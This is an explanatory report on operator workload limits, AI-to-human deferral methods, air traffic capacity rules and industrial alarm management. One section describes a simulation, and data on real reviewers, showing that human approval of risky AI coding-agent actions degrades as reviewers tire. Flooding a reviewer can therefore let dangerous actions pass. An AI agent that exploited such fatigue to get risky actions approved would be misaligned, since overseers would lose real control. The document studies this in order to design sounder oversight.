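These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If every case took exactly three minutes, waits would be roughly half as long. They would be much longer if each reviewer had a separate queue. A single reviewer who receives 15 cases an hour is also busy 75% of the time, but those cases wait an average of nine minutes because nobody else can take them when several arrive together. The model also assumes that cases arrive independently, which is not true when one event causes many of them. For example, a power cut in San Francisco left remote staff with a backlog of requests from driverless taxis.

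Spare time keeps waits short, and it can also help operators perform well. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the team with 60 cases an hour would be slightly over its limit of 56, even though a wait of a minute and a half might be acceptable.

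### When the workload keeps growing

A team that can handle its workload today may not be able to next year, particularly if anyone can use AI to produce more material for it to review. According to Naito, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

If the load grows by a fraction g each year, multiplying capacity by k delays the overload by ln k ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by only 2.6 years. To stay ahead permanently, the organisation has to increase review capacity as fast as the load grows or limit how much work it admits. The argument is weaker for a hospital department that uses AI to read scans, because the number of patients limits the number of scans.

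Naito proposes a protected-workload design that caps the total hours a team spends reviewing, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished cases over to the next week. If cases turn out harder than expected, the team finishes fewer of them instead of speeding up. A cap on the number of cases would protect reviewers less well, because 50 difficult cases can take longer than 100 easy ones.

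A cap on hours creates a backlog, which managers can see, unlike a decline in the quality of review. Patent applications can wait in a backlog for months, but a cap is only part of the answer for systems that need help immediately, such as a driverless car that is blocking a junction.

### One person supervising several machines

Some operators supervise machines that work alone most of the time and occasionally need help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

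fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

NT is neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. IT is interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich call it interaction effort, since much of it is thinking and hard to time.)

The formula also applies to software. Suppose an AI coding agent works for 12 minutes before it needs a decision from a programmer, who takes 3 minutes to make it. Fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or five agents. But each agent needs 3 minutes of attention in every 15, so five agents would keep the programmer busy for all 15. Fan-out is therefore the largest number of agents the capacity inequality allows when the operator keeps no time in reserve.

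Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time that machines spend waiting for attention:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

WT is waiting time, which includes the time a machine spends in a queue while the operator helps another machine and the time before the operator notices its problem. If each coding agent waits an average of 3 minutes, fan-out falls from five to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1, or three.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to solve a problem once they turned to it. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the participant had not noticed the problem averaged 264 seconds. Including waiting time in the calculation reduced the predicted number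 of drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

Even the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, had the 36% reduction. Another version was designed to reduce workload by looking ahead for busy periods and suggesting how to reschedule the work. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the sessions.

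Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. The finding that unnoticed problems caused a large share of the waiting is more persuasive, because it held in both the easier and the harder sessions. It suggests that a designer may gain more by making problems easier to notice than by making them quicker to solve.

Waiting time also rises with the number of machines, and Cummings and Mitchell measured it only with four. A designer who measures it with two machines and uses the result to decide whether an operator can handle eight will overestimate the operator's capacity. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction time to rise too, because the operator has more machines to remember.

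Olsen and Goodrich suggest checking fan-out directly. One way is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials. Another is to give the operator more robots than anyone could manage, then count at intervals how many are working effectively. The second method is quicker, but for a safety-critical system it should be used only in a simulator.

A high fan-out does not guarantee that the machines are useful. Slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This can raise its fan-out even though it gets less done.

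### How air traffic control sets its limits

Air traffic control has set limits of this kind for decades. It divides the sky into blocks called sectors, each with its own controllers, and limits the traffic in each sector according to how much work its controllers can do.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set the baseline number of aircraft in a sector at once from a table, based on how long aircraft took to cross the sector on average. In the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the baseline was 5 aircraft for a 3-minute crossing, 10 for 6 minutes, and 18 for 11 minutes or more. Local managers could adjust these numbers by up to three without further agreement.

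Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, worked out that the table is based on 36 seconds of work for each aircraft as it passes from one sector to the next. If each aircraft stays in the sector for 360 seconds, ten aircraft keep the controllers busy all the time, and the sector is full. This calculation is the original fan-out formula.

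The table worked well for most sectors but tended to allow too many aircraft in very small and very large ones, because it left out other tasks. Welch and colleagues add these in a model that, in simplified form, is:

workload = b + pN + qN²

An air traffic controller's workload in a sector can be modeled as b + pN + qN², where N is the number of aircraft and b is background work that does not depend on traffic. The term pN covers work that each aircraft creates by itself, such as monitoring it and passing it to the next sector. The term qN² covers keeping aircraft apart, because the number of pairs that might conflict grows roughly with the square of N. The sector reaches capacity when the total workload reaches a safe limit.

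The squared term also matters for AI agents. Fan-out is calculated as if machines work independently, but coding agents that edit the same program can interfere with each other, so a programmer who can supervise five agents on separate projects may struggle with five on one project. Five agents form 10 pairs that could interfere, and ten agents form 45.

The FAA has since replaced the table. *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that flight time did not account for differences in workload and complexity between sectors, or for changes over time. In the FAA's current order, *Monitor Alert Parameter*, a workload model provides the baseline, and staff adjust it when storms or equipment failures change what controllers can handle. The order does not specify what percentage of the time controllers may be busy.

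Traffic is allowed to exceed the resulting number, but a forecast that it will do so triggers an alert. Software checks the traffic expected at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, so traffic managers can act before the controllers are overloaded. If the same sector keeps setting off alerts at the same time of day, the managers have to look for a lasting solution, such as redrawing the sector. Many AI review queues have no comparable warning, and managers find out about an overload from the backlog.

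EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, considers an airspace sector to be at capacity when tasks take up 70% of the controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes how a simulation estimates this workload. Each event in a flight, such as entering a sector or changing altitude, creates tasks of known length for the controller. Working controllers from the unit check the simulation's routes, tasks and procedures.

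The other 18 minutes cover recuperation and work that the simulation cannot assign to an event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% by tuning the model against real-time simulations when it first developed the method. A company that uses the same figure for its own reviewers should therefore check how much of their work its records leave out. If reviewers spend half of each hour on unlogged work, such as reading messages and discussing cases with colleagues, they will not have time for 42 minutes of logged reviews.

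The same number of flights can give an air traffic controller very different workloads, depending on how their paths cross. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) points out that a capacity based on average traffic is too high for difficult traffic. One remedy it proposes is to discard every simulated period in which the workload was below average for the number of flights, then recalculate capacity from the rest. In one sector, this reduced the estimate from 48 flights an hour to 41, close to the 40 that the sector's managers had officially declared. The result didn't match the declared figure in every sector, but basing capacity on harder cases seems right for any job in which an overload is dangerous. A designer should find out how many cases reviewers can handle when an unusual number are hard.

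### What the calculations leave out

When an AI takes over the easy cases, the remaining cases take longer on average. Suppose half of the 60 cases an hour take one minute and half take five, for an average of three. If the AI learns to decide all the one-minute cases, the reviewers get half as many cases, but their work falls only from 180 minutes to 150. A manager who assumes that each case still takes three minutes will expect 90 minutes of work and may cut the team from four reviewers to two, who can supply only 120 minutes. Teams should measure L again whenever the AI changes, using the cases that people receive.

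Switching between cases also takes time, since operators have to remember or work out what is happening in the new one. Cummings and Mitchell could track when a participant selected a drone but not when they understood its situation, so they could not separate the switching time from the rest of the interaction. A designer who times people on one machine, or on a batch of similar cases, will miss most of the switching time.

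The formulas assume that an operator performs the same in the last hour of a shift as in the first, but people tire, and their speed and accuracy may change. A presentation published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, includes fatigue, experience and how many hours controllers can sustain a given load among the human influences on a sector's capacity. A rate that a team manages in a one-hour trial may be too high for a whole night.

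All these calculations give only an upper limit, so they don't account for the harm that too little work can do. EUROCONTROL's scale labels anything under 18% a "very light load" but sets no minimum.

An organisation can fill some of these gaps from its own records. Naito suggests plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload, separately for each kind of task, and setting the cap safely below the point where errors begin to rise. Fatigue, switching and hard cases all affect those error rates, so the organisation does not have to model each of them. If errors also rise on quiet days, the same plot could suggest a minimum workload. But ordinary records contain only the errors that somebody found, and an overloaded team may find very few. Naito therefore adds periodic audits, in which the organisation seeds known errors among the real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch.

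## Choosing which cases go to a person

Once a team knows how many cases its operators can review, it has to choose which ones to send them. When an AI passes a case to a person for a decision, researchers call it deferral, or escalation. The simplest rule is to defer the cases the AI is least confident about, as the airport with the leftover design did.

The rule works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, tested a common measure of a language model's confidence, which is how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They asked two small models each question 20 times. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy on one set of maths problems but nearly useless on multiple-choice medical questions. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79%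 of the time and the smaller one 68%, and below full agreement the score was almost unrelated to accuracy. Stronger models may do better, but a designer should check this on the system's own cases, because a confidence rule will never defer an answer that the AI gets wrong consistently.

### Comparing the AI with the person

Confidence also leaves out the operator. A case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for a person, and then a review achieves little. A better rule ranks cases by what a review is likely to save:

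expected saving = (AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error

Suppose an operator has time to review only one of two cases. In the first, the AI errs 10% of the time and the person 2%, and an error does 20 units of harm. In the second, the AI errs 40% of the time and the person 35%, and an error does 1 unit of harm. Reviewing the first case prevents (0.10 − 0.02) × 20 = 1.6 units of harm on average, while reviewing the second prevents (0.40 − 0.35) × 1 = 0.05. The operator should review the first case, even though the AI is more likely to get it right. The confidence rule would have sent the second.

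When some reviews take longer than others, they should be compared by how much they save per minute. A 16-minute review that saves 1.6 saves 0.1 per minute, while a three-minute review that saves 0.6 saves 0.2 per minute. An operator with plenty of the three-minute reviews should therefore do those first.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of ranking to photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Individual doctors made errors on about 5.5% of images and an algorithm on about 4%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group of others. Dividing the images between the algorithm and the doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, so a hospital that compared only the averages and automated everything would make more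 errors than it needed to.

Part of that gain came from doctors spending the time they saved on the remaining images. If a hospital has enough doctor time for one opinion per image and the algorithm handles 40% of the images, the rest can get an average of about 1.7 opinions each (1 ÷ 0.6). A hospital that instead cuts its doctors' hours by 40% will lose this part of the gain. The person's chance of error in the formula therefore depends on how much attention each deferred case gets.

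### Staying within each person's limit

A system has to estimate how likely a person is to make an error on a case they have not seen. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that does this for a whole team and keeps each member within a workload limit.

DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, given the details of the case and who the analyst is. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one person decided each case, while the leading methods for teams assumed that everyone had decided every case. To take account of cost, both models give more weight in training to cases on which a mistake is expensive. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such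 as a day's work. It looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, under two conditions:

- each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, either an analyst or the classifier
- analyst j receives H(b, j) cases in batch b

H is a table with a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. A manager can enter zero for an analyst on leave without retraining anything.

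Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. In this invented example, each analyst has room for one case, and the figures are their chances of being right:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 94% | 60% |

A system that handles cases one at a time gives case 1 to A, who is slightly better at it, which leaves case 2 for B. Together they get an average of 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 cases right. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.84.

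Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. A screening model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier each handled a share of them. In the main version of the test, the penalty was 1 for missing a fraud and 0.057 for rejecting an honest applicant. The table gives the average penalty per 100 alerts, with the screening model set to flag either 5% or 15% of honest applicants.

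| Who decides the alerts | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The highest-rated decision-maker who still has room | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues also raised the cost of missed fraud relative to false alarms to five times its original level and lowered it to one-fifth, which gave six scenarios in all. DeCCaF reduced costs by 8.4% on average, roughly its margin over the method in the fourth row, and was clearly the best in five scenarios. In the sixth, where missed fraud was most expensive and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than chance assignment. Its assignments relied on predictions of which analyst decisions would be correct, and at that cost ratio those predictions were worse than guessing.

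The analysts were simulated and each was given about a tenth of the alerts, so the test does not show how many cases people should get. But two of the paper's practical warnings apply more widely. Some deferral methods train the AI to specialise in the cases it will keep, which leaves it badly prepared to decide the others if staff are away. A good analyst may also receive all the hardest cases and then look worse than colleagues at the next appraisal.

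### Deferring when a queue has built up

Reviewing a fixed number of cases per batch suits work that arrives in batches. If cases arrive continuously, each review delays the others in the queue, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many are waiting. Saketos and colleagues found that the best rule in this situation is to send a query to a person only if the expected loss from the AI's error is greater than the combined loss from the review and the extra waiting it causes.

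In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. One query arrived in every round, but the expert finished a review in only 35% of rounds. With an empty queue, a deferred query waits for 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9, rounds. The wait adds 0.06 to the review penalty, for a total of 0.31, so deferral is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of error is above 31%. With five queries already waiting, the new one waits for about 16 rounds and the total penalty is 0.73. Deferral also delays queries that arrive later, and counting that delay would raise the threshold further.

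This rule protects the expert from overload by accepting worse answers. With five queries waiting, it would release an answer with a 70% chance of being wrong, which is tolerable only if errors do little harm. If the penalty for an error were 20, the same rule would defer any answer with more than about a 4% chance of being wrong, even with five waiting. The queue would fill up, and no deferral rule could fix that. The organisation would have to add reviewers, slow the arrivals or make the AI wait.

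### Operators who tire during a session

DeCCaF gives an analyst's fiftieth case of the day the same chance of success as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their method, FALCON, accuracy depends on n, the number of cases the operator has handled so far in the session. It rises while the operator warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

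- up to case p: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ p)²
- after case p: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Start, peak and floor are levels of accuracy. The operator's accuracy peaks at case p and is halfway down its decline at case m, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, an operator starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

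Each deferral leaves the operator slightly more tired for later cases, so FALCON is trained by trial and error on many simulated sessions to maximize the number of correct decisions over a whole session. At each step it takes into account the current case and how many the operator has already done. A designer also sets lower and upper limits on the operator's share of the cases, such as 55% and 65%, and during training a penalty grows whenever the system goes outside them. This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues use the lower limit only to hit a target share, but it could also guarantee an operator a minimum workload.

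They compared FALCON with four deferral methods that ignore fatigue, on four collections of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, photographs that evoke emotions, and microscope images of bone. The score was accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI. FALCON beat the best of the others by 3.0 points on everyday objects and by between 0.9 and 1.5 on the other three. On everyday objects they also varied how quickly the simulated operator tired, and trained every method on the pattern it would face:

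| Simulated operator | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires gradually | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Drops from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 67.4 | 72.4 |

The benefit is small for people who hardly tire, so how fast real operators tire matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues also ran FALCON with a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. It again outperformed the alternatives, but this was still a simulation. The much larger study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no fall in cancer detection over up to 200 mammograms. With readers like those, FALCON would help little, and if it assumed a steep decline, it would take cases away from people who were still doing them well. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers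 during a session, even after a break.

### Operators whose accuracy drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a method that learns from past sessions how a person's chance of being right changes over time, without assuming a particular curve. It defers a case to the person when their current chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and receives feedback on whether the person was right on the latest deferred case.

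For the most realistic of their three tests, Mou and colleagues used records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. They picked three workers whose accuracy changed markedly. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, another had a brief lapse and recovered, and the third declined more gently. The table shows the combined accuracy of the AI and a simulated version of each worker.

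| Worker | Deferral that ignores time | One rule per position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Gentle decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point gain could easily be chance. In the other tests, the method improved hate speech detection by up to 1.4 points with invented drift curves. On chest X-rays, it raised AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.84.

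These workers were unusual, since only 18 of the 2,571 lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. For the X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of drift from a study of trainee radiologists' reports over the working week and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. This drift was too small to change who should decide a case, so they amplified it and called the result a stress test. Together with the mammogram data, the small size of the original drift suggests that fatigue-aware deferral may add little for professionals working normal hours, and more for people bored enough to stop trying.

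Removing the feedback lowered performance by only 0.36 points at most, because the system could already infer most of what it needed from the worker's position in the session. When a worker's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points, the feedback helped more, by up to 0.58 points. A team might therefore get much of the benefit by finding out when accuracy usually falls and scheduling sessions to end before then. This would also avoid keeping a running record of each person's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use to monitor workers. A system can also estimate load from an operator's surroundings, such as the traffic around a driver.

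Both FALCON and the drift method respond to a tired operator by letting the AI decide more cases, including some it is bad at. Neither includes an option to give the operator a break or bring in a colleague, which would usually be the first things to try in a protected-workload design.

### When escalating more makes a system less safe

Ranking cases is harder when they arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before work can continue. Coding agents, which write software and run commands, create this problem when they ask a person to approve risky actions. A reviewer who is asked about every action may get tired, even though asking about everything seems safest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effects of this fatigue.

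Turan collected 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those at or above a threshold to a reviewer. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe action. With a reviewer who never made mistakes, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

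The tiring reviewer follows this formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number the reviewer can do before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. After 50 reviews, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 50%. From the 65th review on, it stays at 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass at 100% |
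|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C at 25, 42% of the dangerous actions (about 35 of 83) got through at the best escalation rate, compared with 57% (about 47) when the software escalated everything. If the software escalates too few requests, it approves dangerous actions itself, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer uses the reliable early reviews on harmless requests and is worn out when the dangerous ones arrive.

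Turan assumed the fatigue curve, choosing its slope, floor and starting point without measuring real reviewers. The simulation therefore shows that more escalation can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but it isn't evidence that 64% is right for any actual team. The share of dangerous actions is also higher than in ordinary coding work, where most requests are presumably harmless. A separate test of whether people agree on what is risky used three AI personas in place of human raters. They agreed only moderately, with a "pragmatic" persona calling 87 of the actions safe and a "cautious" one calling 45 safe.

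The result also depends on the order of the reviews. Even the exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while automatic approval catches none, so adding low-risk actions could only help if the reviewer took the riskiest ones first. A team with a day's fraud alerts can do this, so it should sort them by expected saving and review them in that order until time runs out. When an agent is waiting for permission, its request can't be ranked against requests that haven't been made yet, so a threshold makes more sense.

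More capacity helps at least as much as a better threshold. In the table, a reviewer with C at 50 who reviews everything misses 39% of dangerous actions, slightly fewer than a reviewer with C at 25 who uses the best possible threshold.

Some evidence from real reviewers can be compared with Turan's curve. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in open-source projects, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The reviewers who became much more approving were also the ones who cut back on comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

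This looks like declining scrutiny, but Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code got better, in which case approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. They had no measure of how many faults the reviewers missed. The change also happened over months, whereas Turan's reviewer wears out within 65 reviews, so the data support the direction of the curve but not its shape.

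### Checking the cases that the AI keeps

When the AI decides a case itself, often nobody finds out whether it was right. Saketos and colleagues describe how this can mislead a system that learns as it goes. The AI answers a few questions of one kind correctly, and the system wrongly concludes that the AI is reliable on them. It then stops sending them to a person, so no further reviews correct the mistake. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most deferral methods with workload limits rely on past records instead of learning on the job. But those records go out of date when the AI or the cases change.

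Saketos and colleagues propose a system that, for each level of the AI's confidence, assumes the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 queries, it treats nine correct answers out of ten as an accuracy of only 15%, 90 out of 100 as 68%, and 900 out of 1,000 as 84%. On the medical questions, a system that took the AI's confidence at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of this cautious system. The calculation assumes that the experts are always right, which real reviewers are not. The cautious system sends people the most cases just after launch, so a team needs more reviewers then than later.

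Even an established system should defer a few cases that its rule would leave to the AI. Mou and colleagues point out that a system which has almost stopped deferring to a tired operator will not detect when the operator recovers. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst some cases at random, which makes appraisals fairer and provides data for retraining. The sample can be small. A team that reviews 60 cases an hour could reserve three of those reviews for randomly chosen cases that the AI would have kept, or 120 in a 40-hour week. If the AI is wrong on 5% of the cases it keeps, the sample will contain about six of its mistakes each week.

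## Limiting alarms and approval requests

In an industrial plant, alarms determine which problems reach a person, but for a long time nobody limited how many there were. Once computers replaced panels of lamps, adding an alarm cost almost nothing. Each alarm seemed sensible to the engineer who proposed it, and nobody had to work out what would happen if hundreds went off together.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

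On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the refinery but kept running the unit that cracks heavy oil into petrol. A valve there had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open, and flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not drain out. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare and broke one of them. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and the damage cost about £48 million.

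According to the report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Priorities did not help them choose, because 87% of the alarms in the system were high priority. HSE also blamed displays that gave no overview of the process and a lack of training for long emergencies. With fewer alarms, the valve would still have been shut, but the operators would have had more time to notice that the vessel was filling up.

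### How many alarms one operator can handle

An HSE survey later found that operators across the industry got about five alarms every ten minutes on average. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, responded with a guide known as EEMUA 191, which set limits per operator. The current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). An American standard, ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart have similar limits. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them into one set of targets:

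| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of alarms at low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | Far from the target |

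An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The limit of ten has reasonable evidence behind it. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of videos of operators handling simulated emergencies, which estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds to deal with. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each alarm needs 49 ÷ 0.8, or about 61 seconds, which allows roughly ten in ten minutes. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken almost four hours of work, and the two operators had a combined 22 minutes.

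Experiments with students on a pipeline simulator support the same conclusion. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that response times did not differ at one, two, five or ten alarms in ten minutes but rose at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop in performance between ten and 20 severe. At the highest rate, students did about 40% better when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them chronologically, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Operators often say they prefer the chronological list, so a designer who simply asks them may choose the worse display. The journal version of the research, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

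The students coped just as well with ten alarms as with one, so these experiments do not explain why the limit for normal running is ten times lower. According to the IChemE guidance, the limit is lower because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. Chemical Engineering adds that operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. The lower limit is best understood as allowing for the operator's other work.

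Plants have found the limits hard to meet. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the limit for normal running, but none stayed within ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and only two came close. At 24 consoles, the rate exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. The companies had tended to submit data from their better consoles. The figures are more than 20 years old, so they are weak evidence about plants today, but they show that publishing a limit is not enough to make plants meet it.

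Designers should allow for operator error even when an alarm system meets every target. HSE's *Control systems* tells engineers to assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, or perhaps one in 100 with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a mistake could destroy the plant, the plant therefore needs an automatic safety device as well as an alarm.

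### Reviewing each alarm

In alarm rationalisation, a team of engineers and operators reviews each of a plant's alarms and asks what the operator should do when it goes off. If the operator has nothing to do, the event should not set off an alarm. IChemE (2021) gives the example of "pump stopped", which is a normal event. The information can still go on a display or in a log. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton, Harrison and colleagues) reports that operators in a 1983 study acted on only 7% of their alarms, so this rule alone could remove many of them.

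Next, the team gives each remaining alarm a priority, based on how bad the consequences would be and how soon the operator has to act. According to the IChemE guidance, if much more than 5% of alarms are high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or the team has set the priorities wrongly.

The team then deals with repeats and duplicates. If a tank's alarm sounds at 80% full, liquid sloshing around that level may trigger it repeatedly. Engineers can fix this by making the alarm clear only when the level falls to, say, 77%, or by adding a short delay. One failed pump may set off separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature, which the display can group under a single alarm for the pump. Other alarms make sense only in certain conditions, so software can switch them off at other times, such as during a planned shutdown.

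A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE guidance suggests that existing plants start with the alarms that sound most often. At one petrochemical plant described by HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week, or about once every 11 minutes, which would have used up nearly the whole allowance for normal running. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%, but the average rate fell by only 26%, from ten alarms every ten minutes to about 7.4. Silencing just those nine would have cut it to about 1.5, so a company should judge a review by how often alarms still sound, not by how many it has deleted.

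Before making any changes, the team can replay the past month's alarms with the proposed settings and count how many would have reached the operator. It should also check whether the new settings would have hidden any alarm that somebody needed.

### What suppression can hide

Operators can also silence an alarm temporarily, which engineers call shelving. Under ISA-18.2, a shelved alarm comes back automatically, for example after a time limit. Otherwise, it could stay silenced if the operator who shelved it forgets about it or goes home. The IChemE guidance recommends that plants monitor the number of shelved alarms, among other measures.

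Stanton and colleagues doubt that suppressing alarms helps as much as engineers expect. They cite an experiment in which software hid 80% of alarms and coloured the rest by importance. With this software, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The software may have hidden alarms that required no action but helped operators understand how the fault was developing.

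Stanton and colleagues had 45 people sort alarm messages into those that mattered and those that did not. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them mattered. People did worse when messages came every second, but the share that mattered made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that engineers should concentrate on defining and presenting alarms well instead of blocking ones that have already gone off.

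The experiment doesn't settle this. It had only five participants for each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it was too short for participants to lose trust in the alarms. But the distinction between interrupting operators and informing them is useful. A plant can silence a message but keep it on a screen where an operator diagnosing a fault can find it. A supervisor should also be able to see which alarms are off, who turned them off and when they will come back on.

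### Hospitals and security teams

Hospital monitors and computer security software produce far more alarms than the plant standards allow. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects some of the most widely quoted figures: up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, from a 2012 review by Cvach, and an invalid-alarm rate of 85% to 99.4%, from a 2023 review by Burdick and colleagues.

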